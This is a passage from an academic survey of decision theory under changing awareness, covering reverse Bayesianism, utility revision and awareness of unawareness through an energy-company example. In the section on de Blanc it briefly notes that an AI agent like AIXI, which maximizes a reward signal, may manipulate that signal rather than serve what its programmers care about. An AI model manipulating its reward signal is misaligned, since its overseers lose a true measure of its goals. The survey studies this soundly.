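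### Linked state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaced the single set of states with several, some of which describe the world in more detail than others. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) sets out the construction.

For example, the richest space might have four states, which specify both whether demand is high and whether a generator is on sale. Two poorer spaces have two states each, one space covering only demand and the other only the generator. The poorest space has a single state that specifies neither. A projection links each richer space to each poorer one by removing details, so that "high demand, generator on sale" becomes "high demand". Schipper notes the resemblance to Savage's small worlds.

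Suppose demand is low and the generator is on sale. The unaware company considers two states possible, "high demand" and "low demand". Both belong to the space that leaves out generators, so "a generator is on sale" is neither true nor false in them. An agent is aware of an event if every state she considers possible belongs to a space that can express it, so the company is unaware of the generator. In this model, this definition of awareness is equivalent to the 1994 definition.

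All three conditions of the 1998 theorem hold here, and so does necessitation. The proof fails at its last step because "not" is defined differently. The negation of an event contains only the states in which the event can be expressed and is false. "The company does not know that it is unaware of the generator" therefore holds in every state whose description includes generators, but not in the states that the company considers. The company can fail to know this and still know that demand is either high or not high. In effect, each vocabulary has its own tautology, and an agent knows only the ones she can express.

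### Partial states and the overconfident investor

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects to any definition of awareness in terms of knowledge. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is fraudulently hiding losses. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he believes he has it. By the 1994 definition, he is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is betting on it.

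An agent with an obsolete world model is often wrong about one thing because it is unaware of another. After the generator goes on sale, the energy company still believes it knows that households depend on a supplier. It has conceived of this proposition but is wrong about it because it has not conceived of the generator. Similarly, Holliday says the investor may be overconfident about profits because he is unaware of some sophisticated type of fraud that his checks could not have detected.

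Holliday's model treats awareness as a separate ingredient. Its states are partial, so they can leave questions open, and each has refinements that settle more. For example, "high demand" leaves open whether a generator is on sale, and two of its refinements are "high demand, generator on sale" and "high demand, no generator on sale". For each state, the model also specifies which partial states the agent is aware of. To be aware of an event, she must be able to distinguish it from its negation within any partial state she is aware of. This requires her to be aware of that state's least detailed refinements in which the event holds and the least detailed ones in which it fails. The unaware company is aware of "high demand" but not of its two refinements about the generator. Because knowledge and belief enter the model separately, the investor can be aware of the possibility that the firm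 is profitable and be sure that it is, even when it isn't.

Holliday avoids the 1998 theorem by weakening plausibility. The sentence "The company does not know that it is unaware of the generator" is true in every state, so it describes the same event as "demand is high or it is not". The company knows that event, which the original plausibility condition rules out. Holliday defends the weaker condition by arguing that an agent can know an event without understanding every sentence that describes it.

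Which model is better depends on its use. The linked spaces track vocabulary, so they suit questions about what an agent could say or put in a contract. But their events do not satisfy all the usual laws of logic. For instance, "E, and either E or F" can differ from E because it brings in the vocabulary of F. Holliday's events do satisfy these laws, and standard results about probability apply to them directly.

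### Reverse Bayesianism

These models describe what an agent is aware of at one time, but they do not determine what she should believe once she becomes aware of more. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) recounts a difficulty that the economist G. L. S. Shackle raised in 1955. If an agent adds a sixth hypothesis to a list of five, she must lower the probabilities of the original five. Shackle doubted that probability theory could handle lists that may be incomplete.

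Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for lowering the probabilities of known possibilities when new ones appear. They build the states from the options and consequences the agent knows of, with each state specifying the consequence of every option. With two options and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third option instead raises the total to eight, because each old state splits into two, one for each possible consequence of the new option.

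Karni and Vierø illustrate both kinds of discovery with examples from history. Columbus could have considered reaching India, turning back or ending up at the bottom of the ocean, but he could not have listed a new continent as a consequence. With nuclear fission, scientists discovered a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which people had long known about. Karni and Vierø also cover a different change, in which an agent discovers a link between an option and a consequence that they had conceived of but thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without realizing that this could spread yellow fever. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried the disease.

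Let P₀ be the agent's probabilities before the discovery and P₁ her probabilities afterwards. For any two old states *s* and *t* that had positive probability, the rule is

P₁(s) / P₁(t) = P₀(s) / P₀(t)

If a new option has split the old states, P₁(s) is the total probability of the states into which *s* has split.

The formula follows from an assumption about preferences. Suppose two options differ only in what they lead to in the old states and have the same consequences in all the new ones. Karni and Vierø assume that discovering the new states does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Before it thinks of the generator, the company is indifferent between a bet worth 1 if demand is high and a bet worth 4 if demand is low, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Neither bet pays anything if the generator comes, so the company should stay indifferent afterwards. High demand must therefore remain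 four times as probable as low demand. (The theory also assumes that the agent's attitude to known risks stays the same, which is a matter of preference rather than belief.)

If the company gives the generator a probability of 0.1, it divides the remaining 0.9 between the old states in the same four-to-one ratio as before.

| Option | High demand (0.72) | Low demand (0.18) | Generator (0.1) | Expected utility |
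|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the plant | 100 | 50 | −100 | 71 |
| Lease capacity | 80 | 80 | 60 | 78 |

The plant is now worth 72 + 9 − 10 = 71 and the lease is worth 72 + 6 = 78, so the company should lease.

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because the change is ordinary Bayesian updating run backwards. If the company later learned that nobody will ever sell such a generator, Bayes' rule would remove the third column and divide the other probabilities by 0.9, which would restore 0.8 and 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities where Bayes' rule removes them, and both keep the ratios between the probabilities of the other possibilities unchanged.

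The formula does not determine the probability of the new state. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not supply an agent's initial probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the company's decision depends on that probability. If it gave the generator a probability of only 0.05, the plant would be worth 80.5 and the lease 79, so the company should still build the plant.

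### When the new possibility is evidence

Suppose the company gives the generator a probability of 0.05. It then reasons that a cheap generator has become conceivable because small motors are improving, and that better motors will also make household appliances more efficient. Demand is therefore more likely to be low even if no generator ever goes on sale. If the odds of high against low demand fall from four to one to three to one, the plant is worth 78.1 and the lease is still worth 79, so the company should lease. Under reverse Bayesianism, it would have kept the odds at four to one and built the plant. The company's reasoning looks sensible, so it is hard to see why it should keep the old ratio.

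The rule is appealing because it is conservative. As Steele and Stefánsson explain, an agent who follows Bayes' rule after learning A becomes certain of A but keeps her old probabilities given A, so she changes her beliefs only as much as the evidence requires. Keeping old ratios when awareness grows looks like the same policy. However, an agent can plan in advance how to respond to evidence that she can describe, and some philosophers think that Bayes' rule governs only such plans. She cannot plan for a particular possibility she has not conceived of, so a rule for awareness growth has to apply to the change itself. Steele and Stefánsson also allow for a more modest reading, on which this rule only describes what it is for beliefs to be stable, and someone who breaks it is not necessarily irrational.

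The philosopher Anna Mahtani has shown that the rule can conflict with itself if it covers every pair of propositions. In one example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also think it equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you give this stranger a probability of 0.2 and keep Bob and the landlord equal, each of them gets 0.4. But then a tenant has a probability of 0.6 and the landlord 0.4, although those two were also equal before. You can keep both ratios only by giving the stranger a probability of zero.

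A defender can answer that the rule applies only to states. The old states were "Bob is singing" and "the landlord is singing", and the ratio of their probabilities has not changed. "A tenant is singing" used to cover one state and now covers two.

This answer also works for one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples. You see your partner, who said she would be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to their being just good friends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you first gave an affair a probability of 0.9 and friendship 0.1. Afterwards you give an affair 0.45, friendship without a party 0.05 and friendship with a party 0.5. The odds of an affair against friendship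 have dropped from 9:1 to 9:11, but they are still 9:1 if you exclude the possibility of a party.

Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern in the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could consider whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they had not conceived of special relativity. After Einstein presented the theory and they accepted it, they became more confident that the measured speed of light does not depend on the observer's speed.

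These cases suggest a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity:

P₁(A | old possibilities) = P₀(A)

Given that one of the old possibilities is true, the agent should assign the same probabilities as before. In the surprise party example, your new probability of an affair, given that there is no party, is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, as it was at first.

Steele and Stefánsson reject this rule too, because of a case in which becoming aware of something new only splits the old possibilities into finer ones. You are deciding whether to see a film at a cinema that shows films in French or German. The film will be either a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that your enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. You know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers. You therefore become more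 confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose you began with a probability of 0.5 for each genre, and you now give simple language a probability of 0.8. If 70 per cent of the films in simple language and 30 per cent of those in difficult language are thrillers, the probability of a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The old possibilities still cover everything here, so Awareness Rigidity requires the probability of a thriller to stay at 0.5. The company's thoughts about motors and appliances have the same effect, since they change the odds between high and low demand even assuming that no generator comes.

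Steele and Stefánsson accept that your earlier belief was mistaken, in that you had evidence about the film all along and failed to use it, but they deny that this defends the rule. You found the mistake by becoming more aware, and someone who has just found a mistake in her beliefs has little reason to preserve them. They conclude that rationality does not require any general rule of this kind. They still think that a restricted version can help identify cases in which old ratios should stay fixed, and they allow that Karni and Vierø's rule may be defensible within the limited models for which its defenders proposed it.

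Other theories do not assume fixed ratios. Karni and Vierø contrast their rule with a model by the economists Ahn and Ergin, in which an agent's probabilities depend on how finely the possibilities are described to her. When a description splits an event into parts, the total probability of the parts can be higher or lower than the probability she gave the event as a whole. The model could describe a person whose estimate of the probability of equipment failure rises when she sees a list of the ways equipment can fail.

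### Separating awareness growth from learning

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can also say that each counterexample conflates two changes. First the agent becomes aware of a new possibility and keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. Then she learns something, and ordinary updating changes those ratios.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives a precise account of how beliefs change when an agent learns of new possibilities and receives evidence about them at the same time. Suppose a patient knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C turns out to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. He cannot apply Bayes' rule directly because he never had a probability for C2. In Piermont's account, he first divides the 1/4 for C between the two variants, and then updates on not having C2.

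If he divides it equally, he has 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Removing C2 and dividing the rest by 7/8 gives

A: 4/7, B: 2/7, C1: 1/7

A is still twice as probable as B, because the news does not count against either. But A is now four times as probable as C, up from twice. If the patient had instead put almost all of C's 1/4 on C1, his beliefs would barely have changed, and if he had put almost all of it on C2, he would have come close to dismissing C altogether. Piermont's rule allows any of these divisions. Its main requirement is that one event may become less probable relative to another only if the evidence has ruled out some part of the first.

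Reverse Bayesianism, as applied to old possibilities that split, is then the special case where the agent becomes more aware and learns nothing else. An observer who sees only the patient's first and last beliefs could wrongly conclude that the patient broke the rule.

But the two-step account restricts beliefs very little in the cases that matter most. Suppose someone tells you that the film is in simple language. This rules out part of "thriller" and part of "comedy", so it contains neither of them whole. You had no earlier view about how difficulty was related to genre, so you may now relate them in any way. Piermont proves that when the evidence contains no old event whole, the only remaining restriction is that whatever had a probability of zero keeps it. He compares such evidence to a paradigm shift, since it can change how the agent sees everything she had considered before. News about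 small motors would be such evidence for the energy company, which could then change its odds between high and low demand to almost anything without breaking the rule.

Steele and Stefánsson have a different objection, which is that the second step is unmotivated because the agent in their examples seems to have nothing to learn from. You already knew about the cinema owner before you thought about the difficulty of the language, and you received no further news. This objection is stronger in some cases than in others. If the company reads about the generator in a newspaper, it becomes aware of the machine and also learns that a newspaper has reported on it, so it is natural to divide the change into two steps. If a manager thinks of the generator while lying in the bath, there is no report to learn from, and only the thought itself can change the odds.

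Piermont accepts that becoming aware can be informative. In his example, a card player sees her opponent make moves that make no sense under the rules she knows and concludes that he is irrational. She then discovers that the game has two variants. She learns nothing definite about the rules of either, but she now suspects that her opponent is playing the other variant sensibly. Counting the discovery itself as evidence could save the two-step account, but then almost every growth in awareness would come with some evidence, since anyone who becomes aware of a thing also learns that she used to be unaware of it. Reverse Bayesianism would therefore seldom apply by itself.

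The company should ask whether the new possibility affects the relative likelihood of the old ones. If the generator is an isolated invention, otherwise unrelated to demand for electricity, keeping the ratio at four to one is a sensible default. If it is one product of a wider change in technology, the company should reconsider the ratio too.

### How people revise their beliefs

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, tested whether people keep their old probability ratios. An early version, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two pre-registered experiments in which participants faced an event they had not foreseen. Participants did not deviate systematically from their old ratios. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one, which suggests they had set no probability aside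 for surprises. Proto, one of the researchers, and his co-authors argued that participants deviated less from reverse Bayesian updating than from standard Bayesian updating.

In the later version of the study, people kept to the rule when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. But when a change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their old model and adopted a completely different view of the uncertainty they faced.

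Experiments like these cannot settle whether people ought to keep their old ratios, but this pattern is roughly what one would expect from the counterexamples. If the generator only takes some customers from an otherwise familiar market, the company's old estimates of high and low demand still have some use. But if most households start to generate their own power and sell the surplus, "high demand" and "low demand" may no longer be the right states to compare, and keeping their ratio at four to one will not help the company choose.

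## How preferences carry over to a new world model

In the company's new table, the plant is worth −100 and the lease 60 if customers have generators. These figures could not have come from the old model, which did not contain those consequences. An agent assigns utilities to consequences as its model describes them, so when the descriptions change, it may be unclear what the old preferences apply to.

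### Descriptions that split, merge or disappear

Suppose the company values each customer it keeps at 10. In its old model, a customer is a household that is connected to the company's lines and buys all its electricity from them. Once generators go on sale, some households stay connected but buy electricity only when their own generator breaks down. "Keeping a customer" has split into two consequences, and the figure of 10 does not determine what either is worth. Consequences can also merge, as when a collector who pays more for one painter's work than for another's learns that both names belonged to the same man.

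A new model may also lack the terms that defined the agent's goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent then cannot work out which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of what exists.

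### Dietrich's rules for surviving consequences

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, extends Savage's theory to agents whose descriptions change. The agent has a list of consequences and a list of states in each "context", or level of awareness. Both lists can be incomplete, and both can be coarse, as when "rich" covers "very rich" and "moderately rich". Dietrich assumes that any of the lists of consequences can occur together with any of the lists of states, and adds six axioms:

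- In every context, the agent can rank all the options she conceives of, and her ranking is transitive.
- Her ranking of two options depends only on the states where their consequences differ. Redescribing the other states does not change it.
- She ranks two consequences the same way whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that are null for her.
- If she would rather bet on one event than on another, she would do so for any prizes, even after redescribing the consequences.
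- She is not indifferent between all options.
- She can add events such as coin tosses to her states until each state is too improbable to reverse a strict preference. Adding them does not disturb her existing ranking, and she ranks bets on them the same way in every context.

For example, if two options have the same consequences in dry weather, the second axiom makes it irrelevant whether the agent thinks of dry weather as one state or as 17.

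Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if she maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules when her awareness changes. The rule for utilities is that, for every consequence *c* that survives unchanged,

U₁(c) = a + b × U₀(c), with b > 0

where U₀ is the old utility, U₁ is the new one, and *a* and *b* are the same for all surviving consequences. The other two rules concern probabilities. Surviving events keep their probability ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism, and enough events, such as coin tosses, have the same probability in every context.

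If three of the company's old consequences had utilities of 50, 80 and 100, their new utilities could be 0, 60 and 100, which are the old figures doubled, minus 100. On the old scale, the company is indifferent between the middle consequence and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, since 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. The rule requires it to remain indifferent, which excludes new utilities of 50, 60 and 100 because the company would then prefer the gamble.

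The rule follows mainly from the second axiom. If the list of consequences changes but the list of states stays the same, the agent must keep her ranking of all options that lead only to surviving consequences. The old and new utilities both represent this ranking, so for those consequences they can differ only in their zero point and unit.

This rule excludes some natural ways of assigning utilities. Suppose someone scores four consequences 1, 2, 3 and 4 by their place in her ranking, and then the second-worst splits into two adjacent ones. The other three now score 1, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 3 and 4. The ratio of the gaps between them changes from 2:1 to 3:1, which breaks the rule.

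On the other hand, when a consequence splits, the rule does not limit the values of its parts. The company could value a full customer at 8 and a backup customer at 2, although it used to value "a customer" at 10. Dietrich describes a stricter, "classical" agent, who values the whole at the probability-weighted average of its parts. If four customers in five are full customers, values of 12 and 2 would fit, because 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. But he doubts that an agent could average over parts she has never conceived of. The company set the figure of 10 with only full customers in mind, so it would be more sensible to keep 10 for them and choose a new figure for backup customers.

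Dietrich shows that sometimes no choice of scales can keep utilities the same across contexts. Suppose poverty is worth 0 in three contexts. In the first, a car is worth 10 and a house 20. In the second, the agent does not think of houses, and a car and a boat are worth 10 each. In the third, she does not think of cars, and a boat is worth 10 and a house 30. Any two contexts share only poverty and one better consequence, so the rule is satisfied. But no choice of units makes all three contexts agree, because a house is worth two cars in the first and three boats in the third, while a car and a boat are worth the same in the second. This conflict can arise only if the agent stops thinking of houses and later thinks of them again. If she only adds or splits descriptions, she can keep a single scale.

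### Placing new consequences on the old scale

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) gives a method for valuing new consequences, as part of a larger theory of decision problems that grow in unpredictable ways. The agent chooses two old consequences, one better than the other, and keeps their utilities fixed. She then assigns a utility to each new consequence by comparing it with lotteries.

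Suppose the company fixes "plant with high demand" at 100 and "plant with low demand" at 50. It is indifferent between "lease with generators on sale" and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of "plant with high demand" and an 80 per cent chance of "plant with low demand". The lease is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60.

"Plant with generators on sale" is worse than both fixed consequences, so no lottery between them can match it. The company instead puts the new consequence into the lottery. If it is indifferent between low demand for certain and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of high demand and a 25 per cent chance of generators, then

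50 = 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × u

and *u* is −100. The same method works for something better than both, such as the business of renting out generators. That business is worth 120 if the company would exchange high demand for a lottery with five chances in seven of the business and two in seven of low demand.

The two fixed consequences must keep their meaning in the new model, and the agent must rank lotteries over old consequences as she did before. Hammond's list of consequences only grows, so the method does not cover a model that removes the old ones. Dietrich's rule also constrains preferences little in that case. It has no effect if fewer than two consequences remain, and if exactly two remain it only preserves their order.

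Both methods rule out changes in the relative gaps between old consequences, though such changes seem quite possible. Someone who has known only candles, oil lamps and gaslight may think an oil lamp much better than a candle. After seeing electric light, she may think that candles and oil lamps are about equally dim and that gaslight is much better than either. It is hard to see why this change is irrational. Treating "an oil lamp when electric light exists" as a new consequence could avoid the objection, but almost any discovery would then make every old consequence new, and the rules would constrain very little.

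Sometimes the agent cannot make the comparison beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what becoming a parent will be like until it happens, and that the experience may change what the person wants. Hammond thinks a growing model can represent such a decision if the experience teaches the agent something without changing her core preferences. He acknowledges that a change in those preferences raises harder questions, which he mostly leaves to others. He also grants that his theory requires only consistency, and that a fuller kind of rationality would also require the utilities to be justified.

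### Translating an old model into a new one

De Blanc wants a procedure that would work even if no old description survives. He considers an artificial agent that has found a better model than the one its programmers understood and used to specify its goal. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the set of possible readings does not change. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc objects that the programmers care about the world, and that an agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

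In his procedure, each model has a finite number of states and specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what the agent is likely to observe in each state. The procedure looks for two maps, one that assigns every new state a probability distribution over old states and one that does the reverse. It scores the maps by how well each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, it translates the current state into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates that result back. The procedure adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between these indirect predictions and the direct ones, for both state transitions and observations, and looks for the maps with the smallest total. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

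De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand on the rightmost square and believes the corridor has four squares, but then discovers that there are five. A computer search from random starting points found several maps that no small change would improve. The table gives the best of ten runs, and the last column shows what the same map would imply for a different goal.

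| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility, if the goal was old square 4 | Utility, if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end. The other goal, old square 3, is less clear because it was both the third square from the left and the one next to the right end, and these are different squares in the longer corridor. The map favours the square next to the right end because this gives the best overall fit between the two models. But the fit depends only on predictions, and the agent may have cared about the distance from the left.

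The procedure assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and that the two models have a similar structure because they describe the same world. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also averages old utilities, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them, so in the energy company's case no translation could give the plant −100.

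### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls it "model splintering" when a goal that was clear in one imperfect model becomes unclear in a better one. *Technical model refinement formalism* introduces his notation, in which a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For the energy company, the features might include whether a household is connected and how much electricity it buys.

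Suppose the company's goal is to have as many customers as possible. In the old environments, every connected household bought all its power from the company, so the number of connections equaled the number of buyers. Counting either one is a natural way to extend the goal to a world with generators, but there the two numbers differ. A goal splinters if it has several natural extensions that disagree about the new environments, or if it has none.

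"Natural" means roughly that the extension is simple to define, though Armstrong has no exact measure of naturalness. He needs a condition like this because the extension "count every customer except the household at number 12 after next Tuesday" also agrees with all the old cases. Without the condition, practically every goal would splinter with every change.

A more detailed model does not always splinter a goal. If the company learns to distinguish brick houses from wooden ones, both kinds still count as customers on any sensible reading. Translating a goal in several steps can hide the ambiguity. If the company first rewrites its goal in a model that records only connections, "count connections" will later look like the only possible reading. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing a new model directly with the cases in which the goal was first defined. If the goal has splintered, he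 suggests that an AI system ask people what they want or act more cautiously.

### When several successors fit equally well

Suppose the company must choose between two tariffs. The first has a low connection charge and would keep 900 households connected, 300 of which would buy all their power from the company. The second has a high connection charge but cheap electricity, and would keep 600 households connected, 500 of which would buy all their power from the company. The first is better if the company wants as many connected households as possible, and the second is better if it wants as many households as possible to buy all their power from it.

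Dietrich's and Hammond's methods allow either answer, because they require the company's new preferences to be consistent with its old ones and both readings meet that requirement. De Blanc's procedure can also end in a tie. For example, an agent might believe that there are two rooms that look alike, with a door between them, and want to be in one of them. If its new model also contains two such rooms, either can stand for the one it wanted. Both translations predict perfectly, but they give opposite utilities. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so they can't be used to break the tie, and the result depends on where the search happens to start.

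This holds for more than these three methods. If two successors agree with the old preferences in every case that the old model could describe, and neither is simpler or fits better, then nothing in the old preferences or the two models favours one over the other. A rule can still pick one, such as the first in alphabetical order, but the agent would have no reason to accept the result.

A compromise between connections and buyers also requires a new preference, because the company's old preferences do not determine how much weight to give each. With equal weights, the first tariff scores 600 and the second 550. If buyers get more than 60 per cent of the weight, the second tariff scores higher.

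Sometimes the agent can choose without settling what its old terms now mean. If a third tariff would keep 850 households connected and 480 buying all their power, it would be nearly the best on both counts, and it would be the best choice overall for any weight on buyers between about 22 and 93 per cent. The company may also remember why it wanted customers. If it wanted them for the revenue, it should work out what each kind of household pays, and it no longer needs to define "customer". This works only because revenue still has a clear meaning in the new model. If the agent valued the old thing for its own sake, it has no further purpose to guide it and has to decide afresh what it values.

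## Giving a value to what has not been conceived

An agent can apply the rules for revising beliefs and preferences only after it has thought of the new possibility. By then, the energy company may already have built its plant. But before it chooses, the company might suspect that its table leaves something out, even though it cannot say what. This is awareness of unawareness, and economists have proposed several ways to include it in the calculation.

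### The catch-all

The simplest way is to add a catch-all, a single entry that stands for everything the agent has not yet conceived of. The company adds a third column to its table, labels it "something else" and gives it a probability *e*. It divides the remaining 1 − *e* between high and low demand in the old ratio of four to one. If the company uses the values that the generator would in fact bring, −100 for the plant and 60 for the lease, it gets

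plant: 90(1 − e) − 100e = 90 − 190e

lease: 80(1 − e) + 60e = 80 − 20e

The two are equal when 170e = 10, so the lease is better once *e* exceeds 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent.

The company cannot make this calculation, however, because it has never thought of the generator and so does not know the figures −100 and 60. It has to fill in the third column without knowing what event the column represents. But only the difference between the two figures affects the choice. Let *d* be the average amount by which the lease would beat the plant if something unforeseen happened. The plant is ahead by 10 if nothing unforeseen happens, so the lease is better when *e* × *d* > 10 × (1 − *e*), or *e* > 10/(10 + *d*).

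| Advantage of the lease if something else happens (*d*) | Probability above which the lease is better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 160 (the generator) | 5.9% |
| 990 | 1% |

The advantage has to be an average because the catch-all also covers pleasant surprises, such as a new industry that moves into the district and buys everything the plant can produce. If pleasant surprises count for enough in that average, *d* is zero or negative and the company should build regardless of the value of *e*.

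### A state space with room for the unknown

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) sets out a theory in which an agent can have preferences about something it cannot describe. The theory starts from the options and consequences the agent knows, and adds one abstract consequence, *x*, which means "none of the above". The same *x* is used whether there is one undiscovered consequence, many or none.

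As in Karni and Vierø's earlier theory, a state specifies what every option leads to. Suppose a patient must choose between two medicines, and each can succeed, fail or have a long-term effect that nobody has thought of, *x*. Three possible outcomes for each medicine give nine states, which Karni and Vierø call the augmented state space. The patient can fully describe the four states in which each medicine either succeeds or fails. In the other five, at least one medicine leads to *x*.

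Standard theories of expected utility would ask the patient to rank every conceivable option, including one that yields "none of the above" whatever happens. Nobody could keep such a promise if nothing new turned up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an option to pay *x* only in the five states where one of the medicines reveals something new. A promise to deliver the new consequence, whatever it is, if someone discovers one, is strange but possible to keep. They prove that if the patient's ranking of such options satisfies their axioms, which are mostly the usual ones, then she values an option *a* at

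EU(a) = Σ P(a leads to c) × u(c) + P(a leads to x) × u*(x)

The sum runs over the known consequences *c*, and u*(x) is the utility of the unknown.

Suppose a patient is choosing between an old medicine and a new one, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and people have used it for so long that she rules out unknown effects. She thinks the new one has a 0.8 probability of succeeding, a 0.1 probability of failing and a 0.1 probability of having some unheard-of effect x. If u*(x) is the value she gives to that effect, the old medicine is worth 0.7 and the new one 0.8 + 0.1 × u*(x), so she should take the new one if u*(x) is greater than −1.

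Karni and Vierø interpret u*(x) as the agent's attitude to the unknown, so a patient with a higher value is more excited by the unknown, or less afraid of it, than a patient with a lower one. But a patient might also have a low value because she has read about the history of medicine and calmly concluded that unforeseen effects are usually bad. Karni and Vierø infer u*(x) from choices, so they cannot tell whether it reflects an emotion or an estimate. Their theory also cannot help a patient who does not yet know which medicine she prefers.

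The theory can show that someone suspects a gap in her own model. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, but takes the old one. If she thought that success and failure were the only possible results, choosing between the medicines would be equivalent to choosing between the bets, and she would have no reason to choose differently. Her choices therefore suggest that she is allowing for some result that neither bet covers.

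The theory also covers what happens to the catch-all after a discovery. Suppose the company gives high demand a probability of 0.72, low demand 0.18 and "something else" 0.1, and then it thinks of the generator. High demand must remain four times as probable as low demand, but the catch-all can change in any of three ways:

| After thinking of the generator | High demand | Low demand | Generator | Something else |
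|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less seems to remain unknown | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| As much seems to remain unknown | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More seems to remain unknown | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Karni and Vierø suggest that geographical exploration had the first effect, because every region that explorers mapped left fewer to find. The discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA had the third effect, because they raised questions that nobody had known to ask. The theory allows all three responses and does not prescribe one.

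The formula applies the same u*(x) to every option, which is awkward for the company because its two options would fare very differently if the generator came. If u*(x) is −100, the company can reproduce the lease's value of 80 − 20e only by treating the lease as one-ninth as likely as the plant to lead to something unknown. But the generator is equally likely to come whichever option the company takes.

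### Several kinds of unknown

Vierø's *Lost in objective translation* (2022) removes this restriction. People often expect different kinds of surprise from different choices. In her example, someone may think that artificial intelligence will bring good surprises in radiology and bad ones in warfare. Medical research can also bring good surprises. Researchers testing sildenafil for angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, discovered the side effect for which people now buy it as Viagra.

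In Vierø's main example, two COVID-19 vaccines have identical scientific descriptions. A person expects that any unheard-of effect of the first would be good and any such effect of the second would be bad, so she prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who goes by the scientific descriptions will record that she prefers "vaccine" to "no vaccine" and "no vaccine" to "vaccine", and will conclude that she is irrational. Her preferences are consistent, because she distinguishes two unknowns where the observer sees one. With two options and two known consequences, the observer counts nine states and she counts 16.

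Outsiders cannot check which kind of unknown a decision-maker had in mind. A contract can specify a payment if a vaccine has an effect not on a list, since anyone can compare the effect with the list, but not if the effect is "a nasty surprise", because people may disagree about whether it was nasty. Vierø therefore keeps the observer's nine states and lets the utility of the unknown depend on the option and the state. In this version, the company can value "something else" at −100 for the plant and 60 for the lease.

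A simple test shows whether someone distinguishes between unknowns. If two options have the same known consequences in every state but one, and both lead to something unknown in that state, a person who treats everything unknown as the same must be indifferent between them. A strict preference shows that she distinguishes at least two unknowns. The test cannot show how many she distinguishes, because an unknown of intermediate value affects her choices in the same way as a mixture of the best and worst unknowns.

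The extra freedom makes the theory more realistic but much less informative. Because it allows a separate number for each option in each incompletely described state, the theory is consistent with almost any choice between options that might lead to something new. The company could not use the theory to justify to shareholders why it valued the plant's unknown at −100, because the theory equally allows +100.

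### Trees that grow

These theories require the agent to list all the states before choosing, even if part of a state's description is only "none of the above". Hammond thinks agents often cannot do this. He represents a decision as a tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. In his theory, the tree can grow new branches in ways that nobody could have modelled beforehand, a change he calls enlivenment.

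His main example is the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, which he tells with four trees:

1. Naive sailors see two options. They can sail near the Sirens' island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late.
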